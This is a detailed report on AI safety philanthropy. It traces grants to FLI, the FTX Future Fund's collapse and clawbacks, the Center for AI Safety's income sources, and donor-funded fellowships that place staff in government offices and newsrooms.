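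FLI's audited accounts report $26.7 million in grants for 2025 but do not name the recipients. They also show that FLI's group of affiliates has grown. Aguirre sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits, including Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia and Future of Life Action and Research, and FLI shares some costs with its affiliates. At the end of 2025, for example, the Future of Life Foundation owed FLI $959,308, and FLI owed it $430,343. These are reimbursements for payroll, consulting and other costs, so they should not be counted as grants.

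FLI calls Buterin's donation "unconditional" and says he has no formal or informal role in its decisions. That protects FLI from the kind of withdrawal that hurt Good Ventures' grantees in 2024, but it also makes his views a poor guide to how the money will be used.

### The Future Fund's short life

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 as part of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's philanthropic arm. In its launch post, the fund said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Its areas of interest included developing AI safely and preventing catastrophic pandemics. Nick Beckstead, the FTX Foundation's chief executive, ran the fund with four others, including Leopold Aschenbrenner and the philosopher William MacAskill.

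The Future Fund tested several ways of giving money away quickly, including a regranting programme that gave part-time grantmakers budgets to spend over about six months. The first group had 21 regrantors, with budgets typically ranging from $250,000 to a few million dollars. At $250,000 each, the budgets would total $5.25 million; at $2 million each, they would total $42 million. These budgets limited what regrantors could recommend, so they should not be added to the grants that resulted.

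In June the Future Fund published its first update on its grantmaking, along with lists of its public grants and regrants. By then it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. Regrantors made 168 of these, worth about $31 million, and staff chose 25, worth about $73 million. The rest came from an open call for applications. EA Forum's *Future Fund* entry gives a lower total, around $100 million, for the fund's whole existence.

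The $132 million is too high as a measure of AI grants because it covers every cause the fund supported and includes investments as well as grants. One of the larger AI grants was $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on language models.

### Unpaid promises and recovery claims

The fund's staff resigned on November 10, 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. They warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments. Some organisations had already hired people or signed leases, relying on those commitments. At best, organisations still waiting for their money could file claims as unsecured creditors of FTX.

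Organisations that had received their money risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets an estate recover payments made in the two years before the filing if the debtor meant to defraud its creditors, or if it was insolvent and received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return. Donations are especially vulnerable because the donor gets nothing of equal value back. A charity that accepted the money in good faith is protected only up to the value it gave in exchange.

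Some recipients returned money without waiting for a lawsuit. The Alignment Research Center announced that it would give back a $1.25 million grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. It received the same amount from Good Ventures in November 2022. A total that counts both grants comes to $2.5 million, twice what the centre would have kept after returning FTX's money.

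The largest settlement with an effective altruist organisation involved Effective Ventures, whose British and American charities housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers advice group 80,000 Hours. In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had agreed to pay the estate about $26.8 million, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, though they had presumably spent some of it. The settlement was about a fifth of the Future Fund's June total, but some of the money the charities received may have come from other parts of FTX.

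The estate also tried to recover nearly $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure and the Center for Applied Rationality, and it sought records of FTX's payments to the Center for AI Safety.

These disputes made public some information that tax returns leave out. An estate has to identify a payment to recover it, so court filings generally give the date, the amount and the company that paid. Large settlements also generally need a judge's approval, which puts their terms on the public record. Tax returns may show a repayment only as an expense or a debt in a later year, while the 2022 return still shows the original gift.

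Court records are incomplete in other ways. They cover payments that the estate chose to pursue, so a grant that it ignored may not appear in them. A grant that FTX promised but never paid will appear only if someone filed a claim for it. A full record of the Future Fund's grants would have to combine its grant lists with the court docket and the recipients' accounts.

### Which figure belongs in a total

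| Stage | Buterin's gift to FLI | FTX Future Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | $665.9 million | $100 million to $1 billion planned for 2022 |
| Value realised or awarded | About $391–542 million | About $132 million awarded by June 2022, for all causes |
| Known spending | $44.7 million on FLI's own work by the end of 2025, plus grants | No complete public figure |
| Returned | Nothing | $26.8 million from Effective Ventures, plus smaller sums |

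The headline figure for Buterin's gift is misleading mainly because of timing and the cryptocurrency's price. Even the lower estimate of the gift's value is far more than FLI had spent on its own work by the end of 2025. Counting the whole gift as AI safety funding for 2021 would make that year's funding look exceptionally high, although most of the money was not yet paying for anyone's research or advocacy. Kindora's profile appears to put the Lightcone Foundation's assets at $174.4 million at the end of 2024, more than it held two years earlier despite its grants. It is better to count the money when it leaves FLI and its affiliates, and to list the unspent endowment separately.

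The right figure for the Future Fund depends on what the total is for. A study of how much money influenced decisions in 2022 should count the awards, because organisations planned around them, but a measure of how much support the field kept should subtract unpaid promises and repayments. Adding the full $132 million to other funders' totals can also count some work twice, if another donor took over funding it after the collapse.

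## Tracing one recipient's income: the Center for AI Safety

The Center for AI Safety is a San Francisco charity that does research, trains newcomers and promotes safety standards for AI. It was formed in April 2022 and is led by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement, signed by many AI researchers and company executives, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

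FTX, Good Ventures, SFF and several donor-advised funds have given the Center money, so tracing its income uses most of the records covered so far. Subtracting the payments that can be traced to a payer from the Center's total income for 2022 to 2024 leaves about $9.7 million, or 29 per cent of the total, with no identified payer.

### Step 1: Take total income from the recipient's returns

Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc* reproduces the center's 2022 Form 990, which lists contributions of $6,658,500 (page 1, line 8) and total revenue of $6,660,060 (page 1, line 12). The remaining $1,560 was interest and miscellaneous income.

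For the next two years, Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site that compiles grant data, uses ProPublica's figures for total revenue, which were $16,089,191 in 2023 and $10,235,085 in 2024. These totals may include some interest or fees that did not come from donors. The sum for the three years is $32,984,336.

The balance sheet in the Center's 2022 return lists prepaid expenses and unpaid bills, which means the Center uses accrual accounting and should count firm pledges as income. But the balance sheet lists no pledges receivable, so at the end of 2022 the Center was not counting any money it had yet to receive. The Center held $5.9 million in cash at that point, having spent only $816,760 in about its first eight months.

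### Step 2: List the grants that funders announced

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, announced four grants to the Center. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* lists a grant of $5,160,000 for general support, awarded in November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* lists another of $4,025,729 from April 2023. A third grant, of $1,433,000, funded a philosophy fellowship.

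The fourth grant, which Good Ventures dates to October 2023, was $1,866,559. Open Philanthropy called it an "exit grant" that would cover about one year of the Center's operations. The name implies that the funder did not plan to continue its regular support, but the grant page gives no reason. The four grants total $12,485,288.

SFF recommended $909,000 in the second half of 2023, as well as an award of about $22,000. Its Initiative Committee gave $1 million of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety*. The 2025 round added $289,000, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, but the calculation excludes that amount because it belongs with a later tax return.

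### Step 3: Search the funders' returns

The lists from step 2 show what funders awarded. Their tax returns show who paid, and also turn up donors who announced nothing.

The Center's tax number, 88-1751310, is the most reliable search term. It works for grants listed on Schedule I, but Good Ventures Foundation lists recipients only by name and address. The name alone is unreliable because some records call the Center the "Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety", but its street address, 505 Montgomery Street, confirms that it is the recipient.

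Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2023 lists two payments to the Center for general support, $5,160,000 and $4,025,729. Both match Open Philanthropy's announcements to the dollar. The exit grant came too late for that return and should be in the one for the year to June 2024, which appears in ProPublica's index. Longterm Wiki lists about $1.9 million from Good Ventures in 2024, which is almost certainly the exit grant.

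Grant-search services save a reader from opening hundreds of other returns. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* finds 12 grants from nine funders in 2023 and 2024, worth $13.0 million in all. Apart from the two Good Ventures payments, they are:

| Payer | Year | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2023 | $1,455,200 | "Sciences" |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2024 | $1,050,540 | "Sciences" |
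| Georgetown University | 2024 | $360,869 | Subaward |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | 2024 | $333,333 | AI safety research |
| Vanguard Charitable | 2024 | $216,000 | Recipient's exempt purpose |
| Manifold for Charity (Manifund) | 2024 | $190,000 | Removing hazardous knowledge from AI models |
| Vivian & Paul Olum Charitable Foundation | 2024 | $100,000 | General |
| Daffy Charitable Fund | 2023 and 2024 | $100,000 | General support |
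| Good Forever Foundation | 2024 | $1,000 | General support |

No single service has a complete record of the center's grants. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety* includes a $909,000 grant from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, but Grantable's list does not. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* adds the National Philanthropic Trust, a large sponsor of donor-advised funds, and the DW Gore Family Foundation, but gives no amount for either.

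The next task is to match these payments with the announcements from step 2, to avoid counting the same money twice. The Founders Pledge grant is exactly the size of SFF's 2023 recommendation, and SFF sometimes pays through other organisations' donor-advised funds, so the two entries are probably one grant.

The Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payment for 2023 is harder to match to specific grants. It may combine the philosophy fellowship ($1,433,000) and SFF's small award (about $22,000), which total $1,455,000. That is $200 less than the payment, a difference rounding could explain. SFF keeps a donor-advised fund at the foundation, some of Coefficient Giving's grants also go through donor-advised funds, and Good Ventures' list of payments to the Center does not include the fellowship. The match is plausible, but the payment's only stated purpose is "Sciences", and the amounts could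 match by chance.

Georgetown's subaward may include money that Open Philanthropy had already given to the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, but Grantable's entry does not show which part of the university paid it.

Without the matching, the public record would appear to explain all of the Center's income, when nearly a third has no known payer. Every announcement from 2022 to 2024, every payment in the funders' returns and the FTX money described below add up to $34.8 million, which is $1.8 million more than the Center's entire income.

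### Step 4: Add the payments known from court papers

The funders' returns above don't show FTX's payments to the Center, but court papers mention them. On October 25, 2023, the exchange's new managers asked the bankruptcy court for permission to subpoena the Center. They said in their motion that FTX had transferred at least $6.5 million to the Center in 2022, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reports that the payments were made between May and September of that year and that, according to FTX, the Center had rejected its requests for information.

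The Center's first tax return reported $6.66 million in income for 2022. That total can't include in full both FTX's $6.5 million and the $5.16 million Open Philanthropy awarded in November 2022, which together come to $11.66 million. Someone who had seen only the grant databases, without the FTX figure, would assume that Open Philanthropy's grant made up most of the Center's income that year.

The most natural explanation is that FTX supplied nearly all of the Center's income in 2022 and that the Center recorded the Good Ventures grant in 2023. Good Ventures paid the grant before the end of June 2023. The Center's 2022 balance sheet lists no pledges, which suggests that it did not yet have a binding promise at the end of December. If so, the award date in a funder's database can be earlier than the date when the recipient may count the money as income.

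It is also possible that another charity held some of the FTX money for the new organisation, and that the Center recorded only part of it in 2022. The public copy of the return's Schedule B usually includes the amounts, so it could settle this. A line for $5,160,000 would show that the Good Ventures grant belonged to 2022 after all.

On its 2022 return the Center recorded no debt to FTX, although FTX had by then been bankrupt for seven weeks and the Center still held most of the year's income in cash. Its only liabilities were about $100,000 in ordinary bills. FTX's estate later collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. If the Center was one of them, its net support from FTX is less than $6.5 million, and the repayment should appear in a later year's accounts.

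### Step 5: Put each grant in the right year

Spreading a multi-year grant over its term shows how much work it supports each year. But to explain the income on a tax return, a reader has to follow the recipient's books, which may record the whole grant in a single year.

For example, spreading the exit grant over 12 months from October 2023 puts about $467,000 in 2023 and $1.4 million in 2024. The Center's accounts probably record the full $1,866,559 in a single year. The table in step 6 follows Longterm Wiki and puts it in 2024, but it would belong in 2023 if the grant was a binding promise made that October.

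FAR.AI, a technical research group, received a much larger multi-year grant. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* announced the commitments the group obtained during 2025. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* shows that $28,675,000 of that total came from a single three-year grant that Coefficient Giving made in September 2025. Spread evenly, the grant provides about $9.6 million a year, less than a third of the announced total. Counted by month from September, it provides $3.2 million for 2025, $9.6 million for each of the next two years and $6.4 million for 2028.

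The same check casts doubt on the "multi-funder" description. If the total was just over $30 million, this one grant was about 95 per cent of it. After SFF's 2025 award of $919,000, roughly $400,000 would remain for Schmidt Sciences, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the AI Safety Fund and an earlier Coefficient Giving grant from April. The total may have been somewhat higher, but FAR.AI still depended on one funder for most of the money it announced.

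Ignoring the timing of grants can also make a healthy organisation look as if it is collapsing. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a Substack essay, reports that Redwood Research's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The essay treats the drop as a sign of fragility but allows that a grant cycle may have ended. A group that records a large grant in one year and spends it over the next two would have similar accounts.

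### Step 6: Calculate what remains

The table puts each payment in the year in which the Center most likely recorded it.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $6,660,060 | $16,089,191 | $10,235,085 | $32,984,336 |
| FTX | $6,500,000 | – | – | $6,500,000 |
| Good Ventures | – | $9,185,729 | $1,866,559 | $11,052,288 |
| Donor-advised fund sponsors and Founders Pledge | – | $1,505,200 | $2,225,540 | $3,730,740 |
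| SFF's Initiative Committee | – | – | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Other payers | – | – | $985,202 | $985,202 |
| Total traced | $6,500,000 | $10,690,929 | $6,077,301 | $23,268,230 |
| Share traced | 97.6% | 66.4% | 59.4% | 70.5% |
| Not traced | $160,060 | $5,398,262 | $4,157,784 | $9,716,106 |

Income counts as "traced" here if the records identify a payer or a recommender, even if they don't show whose money it was. For example, about $1.4 million of the traced total came from donor-advised funds and matches no announced grant.

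Several entries are uncertain. If the exit grant belongs to 2023, the traced share rises to 78 per cent in that year and falls to 41 per cent in 2024, while the three-year total stays the same. If the fellowship grant was not part of the Silicon Valley payment, it accounts for another $1.4 million of the center's income. But the Initiative Committee's $1 million may be part of the $1,050,540 that the Silicon Valley foundation paid in 2024, in which case the table counts it twice.

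Some SFF money may also be missing from the table. Longterm Wiki puts SFF's grants to the Center at about $3.8 million for 2024 and 2025, but the two awards from those years listed in step 2 total only $1.3 million. Some of the other $2.5 million may already be in the table under Founders Pledge or the Silicon Valley foundation. If none of it is in the table and all of it belongs to 2024, the untraced amount for that year drops from $4.2 million to about $1.6 million.

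*Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts Open Philanthropy's share of the Center's revenue in 2022 and 2023 at nearly half. The first three grants total $10.6 million out of $22.7 million, or 47 per cent, so the claim holds for the two years combined, but it describes neither year well. On the most natural reading of the returns, Open Philanthropy supplied nothing in 2022, when the Center relied on FTX's money, and about two-thirds of the income in 2023. The essay does not mention FTX's payments to the Center. Over all three years, including the exit grant, Open Philanthropy's share was 38 per cent.

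Most explanations for the missing $9.7 million are innocent. People who give directly to a charity do not appear in any public return, and neither do most companies. The National Philanthropic Trust and the DW Gore Family Foundation gave unknown amounts. Impala reports that the largest grant of 2024 was more than $1.9 million. This is either the exit grant rounded up or a gift from a funder missing from the table. In the second case, it would explain nearly half of the year's remainder. Interest could account for some of the rest. The Center earned $47 on its cash in 2022, but the same $5.9 million at 5 per cent interest would have earned almost $300,000 the next year.

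The gap could also have less innocent explanations. A donor with a financial interest in how governments regulate AI might use a donor-advised fund to stay anonymous. A funder might leave a grant out of its database because the work was politically contentious, as Coefficient Giving's publication policy allows. The Center might prefer not to name a donor whose reputation could embarrass it. These records contain no evidence for any of these explanations. The size of the remainder isn't evidence either, because ordinary private gifts would produce the same number.

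A reader could try to reduce the missing amount by first searching the National Philanthropic Trust's Schedule I for the Center's tax number, then comparing the amounts on the Center's own Schedule B for 2023 and 2024 with the payments in the table. Any large amount left over would at least show whether the missing money came from a few big donors or many small ones.

The untraced share grew as Good Ventures, the Center's largest known funder, withdrew. Good Ventures' payments fell from 57 per cent of the Center's income in 2023 to 18 per cent in 2024, and the donors who replaced part of that money were harder to identify. The change probably made the Center less dependent on one source.

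### The separate lobbying organisation

The Center's sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a 501(c)(4) that dates from July 2023. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* shows that in its first half-year the Fund received $718,870, all in contributions, and spent $139,139. It paid more than half of that, $80,208, to its director, Varun Krovi. Hendrycks is president of both organisations, and Bri Treece, the charity's chief operating officer, is the Action Fund's secretary.

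The return therefore shows how much the Action Fund raised, who ran it and what it spent, but not who its donors were. A reader could find some of them by searching the returns of charities and foundations for the Action Fund's name or its tax number, 93-2442608, but this would not identify any individuals who gave.

The charity may have been one of the Action Fund's donors, and its 2023 return should list any grant it made to the fund. If it made one, the two organisations' combined revenue for that year, $16.8 million, counts that money twice.

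The two groups also share a street address, so they are easy to confuse in a return that gives no tax numbers. Good Ventures' 2022–23 return doesn't have this problem because it covers the year to June 2023, before the Action Fund existed. In later returns, the recipient's status can help distinguish them. Good Ventures marks public charities "PC" and recipients that are not charities "NC", so an entry for the Center for AI Safety marked "NC" would suggest that the money went to the lobbying side.

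## Fellowships that place people in government and newsrooms

Coefficient Giving has funded the Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which pay people to work inside other institutions, such as a Senate office or *Time* magazine. The host gets free or cheap staff, and the public usually sees the host's name but not the donor's. The Center for AI Safety's researchers and lobbyists, by contrast, work under the center's own name.

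### How Horizon chooses and places its fellows

Horizon is a Washington charity that trains specialists, mostly in AI and biotechnology, and pays them to work in policy jobs. Its co-founder and executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, was on the team that launched CSET. He found there that it was risky to hire people who knew the technology but had no policy experience, as he explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023).

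Open Philanthropy incubated the programme because Zwetsloot did not yet have a charity to run it. In January 2022 it recommended $2,869,940 for that year's cohort of the Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship. The money covered grants to fellows and some of their hosts, plus running costs. Horizon then took over the programme as a separate nonprofit.

Applications for the 2027 cohort closed on August 30, 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Zwetsloot said Horizon looks for people who would accept a government salary in the long run. Fellows train part-time from January to March, mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write for policymakers. They look for a host in April and May. Fellows decide where to apply, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews,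 and most fellows receive several offers, according to Opportunity Desk (2026). A fellow can spend one year at a think tank and a second in Congress, or the reverse.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service funds its fellows' placements. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest cohort so far. Past hosts include the White House, the Department of Commerce and Senate committees. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 plus a health-insurance stipend, and recent graduates earned $70,000. A later call for applicants, which Rutgers University posted, gives a pay range of $78,000 to more than $190,000.

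### Horizon's donors

Horizon reported income of $11,937,990 on its 2022 tax return, but the public copy omits its large donors' names and the amounts they gave. The funders' own returns disclose both. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $11,837,990 from Good Ventures and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, which together exactly equal Horizon's reported income.

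Horizon's return also gives away the size of the larger gift. To show that it has broad support, a public charity subtracts whatever each large private donor gave above 2 per cent of the total. For Horizon, 2 per cent was $238,760, and Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* shows that it subtracted $11,599,230. If only one donor was over the limit, that donor gave

$11,599,230 + $238,760 = $11,837,990,

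which is exactly the Good Ventures grant. Two donors over the limit would have had to give $12.1 million between them, more than Horizon's entire income. The same sum works for any new charity with a single dominant private donor.

Later years are much harder to trace.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon's revenue | $11,937,990 | $4,351,283 | $13,091,933 |
| Good Ventures and the Action Fund | $11,937,990 | – | – |
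| Sponsors of donor-advised funds | – | $5,000 | $11,225,835 |
| Other named funders | – | $135,000 | $319,741 |
| Not traced | – | $4,211,283 | $1,546,357 |

In 2024 about 86 per cent of Horizon's income came through donor-advised funds, mainly at the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Horizon may have found many new donors, which Zwetsloot said in 2023 it had to do. Or much of the money may still have come from Moskovitz and Tuna, because Coefficient Giving sends some of its grants through such funds.

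The table leaves out a $6,451,344 payment from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation that Grantable lists for 2022. Known grants already account for all of Horizon's income that year, and the payment is larger than its total income for 2023. Including it would bring the listed grants to $30.1 million, more than the $29.4 million Horizon reported receiving over the three years.

Horizon ended 2024 with $19.9 million in net assets, enough for almost four years of spending at that year's rate, so it could keep operating for some time if it lost a major donor. It also funds other groups that place scientists and technologists in government. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $544,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, $240,000 for TechCongress and $150,000 for the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

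### Politico's 2023 investigation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was leading work on AI legislation with senators Martin Heinrich, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds and Todd Young, both Republicans. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), a summary of the investigation, reports that Heinrich, Rounds and Young each had an Open Philanthropy-funded fellow working on AI or a closely related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, and for two congressional committees helping to develop AI rules.

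Critics told Politico that the arrangement was a conflict of interest. They feared that the network's focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Lazzaro said the practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay fellows in government.

Tax records show that Good Ventures and the Action Fund supplied all of Horizon's income in 2022. That income was more than twice what Horizon spent in 2022 and 2023 combined.

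Lazzaro's description of the influence as "covert" is less convincing. The first cohort's programme had Open Philanthropy's name in its title, and Open Philanthropy published the grant amount and the fellows' names and hosts. The link became less obvious when the fellowship took Horizon's name, but people could still find it.

Zwetsloot answered the criticism in the Chronicle interview, about seven weeks after the investigation. He said he had run the project independently from the start, that Horizon takes no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on. Horizon refuses money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Two of his examples of fellows' work, checking AI tools for equity and helping to run the government's free Covid test programme, have little to do with human extinction.

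This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy gave fellows instructions, but a funder can also exert influence by choosing which experts to pay for. Open Philanthropy classified the fellowship under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and biosecurity, and Horizon recruits mostly in those two fields. An office that can't afford another adviser can get an AI specialist through Horizon at no cost, but probably not a housing expert.

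Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, reported that Politico's articles had bothered Open Philanthropy, which in 2025 hired more staff with experience in political communications. Tani also describes the Politico story as being about Democratic offices, but two of the three senators working with Schumer were Republicans.

A legislator who takes on a Horizon fellow knows that Horizon is paying, but may not know who funds Horizon. Constituents know less, because memos to a senator are rarely public and do not list funding sources. Lobbying reports do not reveal the funding either, because Horizon reported no lobbying on its 2022 return and its fellows work for their hosts.

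The evidence for Horizon's results is mostly about careers. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service, which is impressive but is little evidence of an effect on laws or regulations. Lazzaro lists the offices where fellows worked without identifying a provision that any of them changed. Researchers could better assess Horizon's influence by comparing offices that got a fellow with offices whose offers fellows turned down during matching. This would be a reasonable comparison because both groups wanted an AI specialist. If the offices that got a fellow went on to introduce more bills about catastrophic risk, that would be some evidence of influence.

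### Tarbell's fellows, grants and donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism launched in 2022 and funds reporting on AI. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship that includes a nine-month placement at a news organisation. Hosts have included Bloomberg, *The Guardian*, *Time*, NBC News, *The Verge* and the *Los Angeles Times*. *Tarbell program for AI reporting seeks applicants* (Roush, 2026) lists stipends of $60,000 to $80,000 for early-career fellows and $90,000 to $110,000 for senior fellows. Tarbell also makes grants for individual reporting projects, offers residencies to experienced writers, and publishes a newsletter, *Transformer*.

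In September 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $999,000 to Training for Good, the charity that then ran the Tarbell fellowship, according to Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. Open Philanthropy gave Tarbell another $2.9 million in August 2025. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists ten other donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Future of Life Institute and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation.

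In September 2026, Tarbell returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, the former head of Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm.

The Tarbell fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Newsrooms that are cutting staff have a reason to take donor-funded fellows. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow started.

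### Editorial independence and disclosure

Tarbell says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles, and fellows answer to their hosts' editors. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and *The Verge*'s parent company told Tani the same. Coefficient Giving's communications director, Naina Bajekal, a former executive editor of *Time*, said the funder has "no involvement in coverage decisions". Tani found that fellows had produced scoops, some of them critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

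These rules apply after Tarbell has chosen a fellow. According to the Examiner, Tarbell says on its website that it judges applicants on journalistic skill and understanding of AI, "not ideological alignment". But it had earlier described its ideal applicants as people concerned about the potential risks of advanced AI. In its call for 2026, *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, Tarbell asks for people who are "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence". The new wording is more neutral, though it may still appeal most to people who already expect AI to change the world. In its fundraising appeal, Tarbell listed journalists' scepticism about large-scale risks from AI as one reason newsrooms would fail to cover the subject urgently enough.

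A story paid for by a reporting grant ends with a line naming Tarbell, but readers have to visit its website to learn who funds Tarbell. The site names donors and gives some amounts in broad ranges, such as $100,000 to $1 million for FLI.

An NBC News story in late 2025 exposed the weakness of this system. The reporter, a Tarbell fellow, revealed that OpenAI had used legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it, including FLI. OpenAI complained privately to NBC that FLI helped to fund Tarbell, and NBC then added a disclosure. Readers should have been told about the funding from the start, although the complaint did not show that anything in the story was wrong.

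Naming a donor only when it appears in a story would still miss many conflicts. Coefficient Giving funds a large share of the researchers and think tanks that AI reporters quote, so an article may rely on its grantees as experts without mentioning it. Sources can also become donors. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, recommended a $10,000 donation to Tarbell through Manifund after several of its journalists had contacted him for articles. He praised their accuracy and critical questions, and said he did not mean that they shared his opinions. He may well be right about their work, but readers of an article that quotes him would want to know about the donation.

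### What "$7,600 per article" measures

In 2026 The Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* attacked Tarbell as an influence operation and said Tarbell paid journalists an average of more than $7,600 for each article it supported. The Dossier attributes the figure to Tarbell's "public accounting" but gives neither the total spent nor the number of articles, so readers can't recompute it from the article.

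Tarbell's appeal puts its planned reporting grants for 2025 at $350,000 in one line and $400,000 in another. At $7,600 each, that would pay for 46 to 53 articles. Its grants then ranged from $1,000 to $15,000, so an average of $7,600 is plausible. Dividing the $350,000 by the about 25 projects Tarbell had funded by then gives $14,000, but this mixes one year's budget with a count covering several years.

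The figure therefore looks like the average size of a reporting grant. It does not measure what journalists earn from an article, because a grant can cover any reporting cost as well as their time (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center accepting AI fellowship applications*). It also leaves out Tarbell's staff and most of its fellowship spending. A fellow with a $70,000 stipend would cost about $1,800 per article if they published weekly during a nine-month placement, or about $7,800 if they published one investigation a month. The cost per article depends mostly on how long a story takes, and does not show whether the money changed the story.

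The Dossier's better argument, which does not depend on the figure, is that choosing which pitches to fund is a form of editorial power, even if nobody at Tarbell reads the article before publication. A panel scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff make the final decision when the panel's members disagree.

### Has Tarbell changed the coverage?

The Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It published no counts and did not compare fellows with other reporters. Fellows were hired to cover AI in a year when regulation was a major story, so the result would be unsurprising even if Tarbell had no influence.

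Many of the examples also fit poorly with the charge that donors are promoting fears of extinction. Fellows wrote about deepfakes, chatbots that might encourage self-harm, bias, cheating and the energy that data centres use. Critics accuse Open Philanthropy's network of neglecting such present-day harms in Washington. The donors may be getting more critical coverage of AI companies without much more attention to extinction, the risk that concerns them most.

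A better study would compare fellows with other junior technology reporters at the same outlets in the same months. Researchers could also check whether pitches Tarbell narrowly rejected were published anyway, with similar angles. Neither Tarbell nor the two critical articles cites such a study. Tarbell reports that 42 per cent of its full-time fellowship alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets, but that figure, like Horizon's, measures careers.

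### Paying online creators

Some groups now pay people who already have large audiences. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, sponsors videos on other YouTube channels. Videos on its own channel received just over 8,000 views in total across 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

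| Videos | Views |
|---|---|
| Everything on ControlAI's own channel, 2025 and 2026 | Just over 8,000 |
| One paid collaboration, 2025 | 1.6 million |
| One sponsored episode of *SciShow* | 1.8 million |

The *SciShow* episode got about 225 times as many views as ControlAI's entire channel. ControlAI was buying access to an audience that *SciShow* had built over many years, and much of that audience would probably have watched an episode on another subject. The prices are not public, so the cost per view cannot be calculated.

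View counts also don't show whether anyone changed their mind, and they can depend heavily on presentation. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said that one of his videos did poorly until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and that it then reached 10 million views.

Despite the sponsorship of *SciShow*, its best-known figure, Hank Green, told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. He has also done unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with people who hold different views of AI.

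Other programmes fund creators directly. FLI has supported 30 projects since it launched a digital media programme in 2025, and plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in Berkeley, requires 60 per cent of what fellows make during the programme to be about AI's effects on society. Tarbell and Horizon have no comparable quota. Frame fellows can choose what to say, and some concentrate on jobs instead of extinction.

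YouTube requires creators to declare paid promotion, so viewers should at least learn that somebody paid for a sponsored video. To find out who funds the sponsor, they have to search another organisation's records, possibly in another country. The Inquirer's article includes no data on how the videos affected opinion. It reports research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists working on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI.

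### What AI companies pay for

OpenAI, whose complaint led to the NBC disclosure, also funds journalism. In July 2026 it promised the American Journalism Project, which supports local news, another $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits over two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026). Tom Rubin, OpenAI's chief of intellectual property and content, said such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". In September, OpenAI (2026) announced a programme of tools and training for journalists, starting with two American journalism schools.

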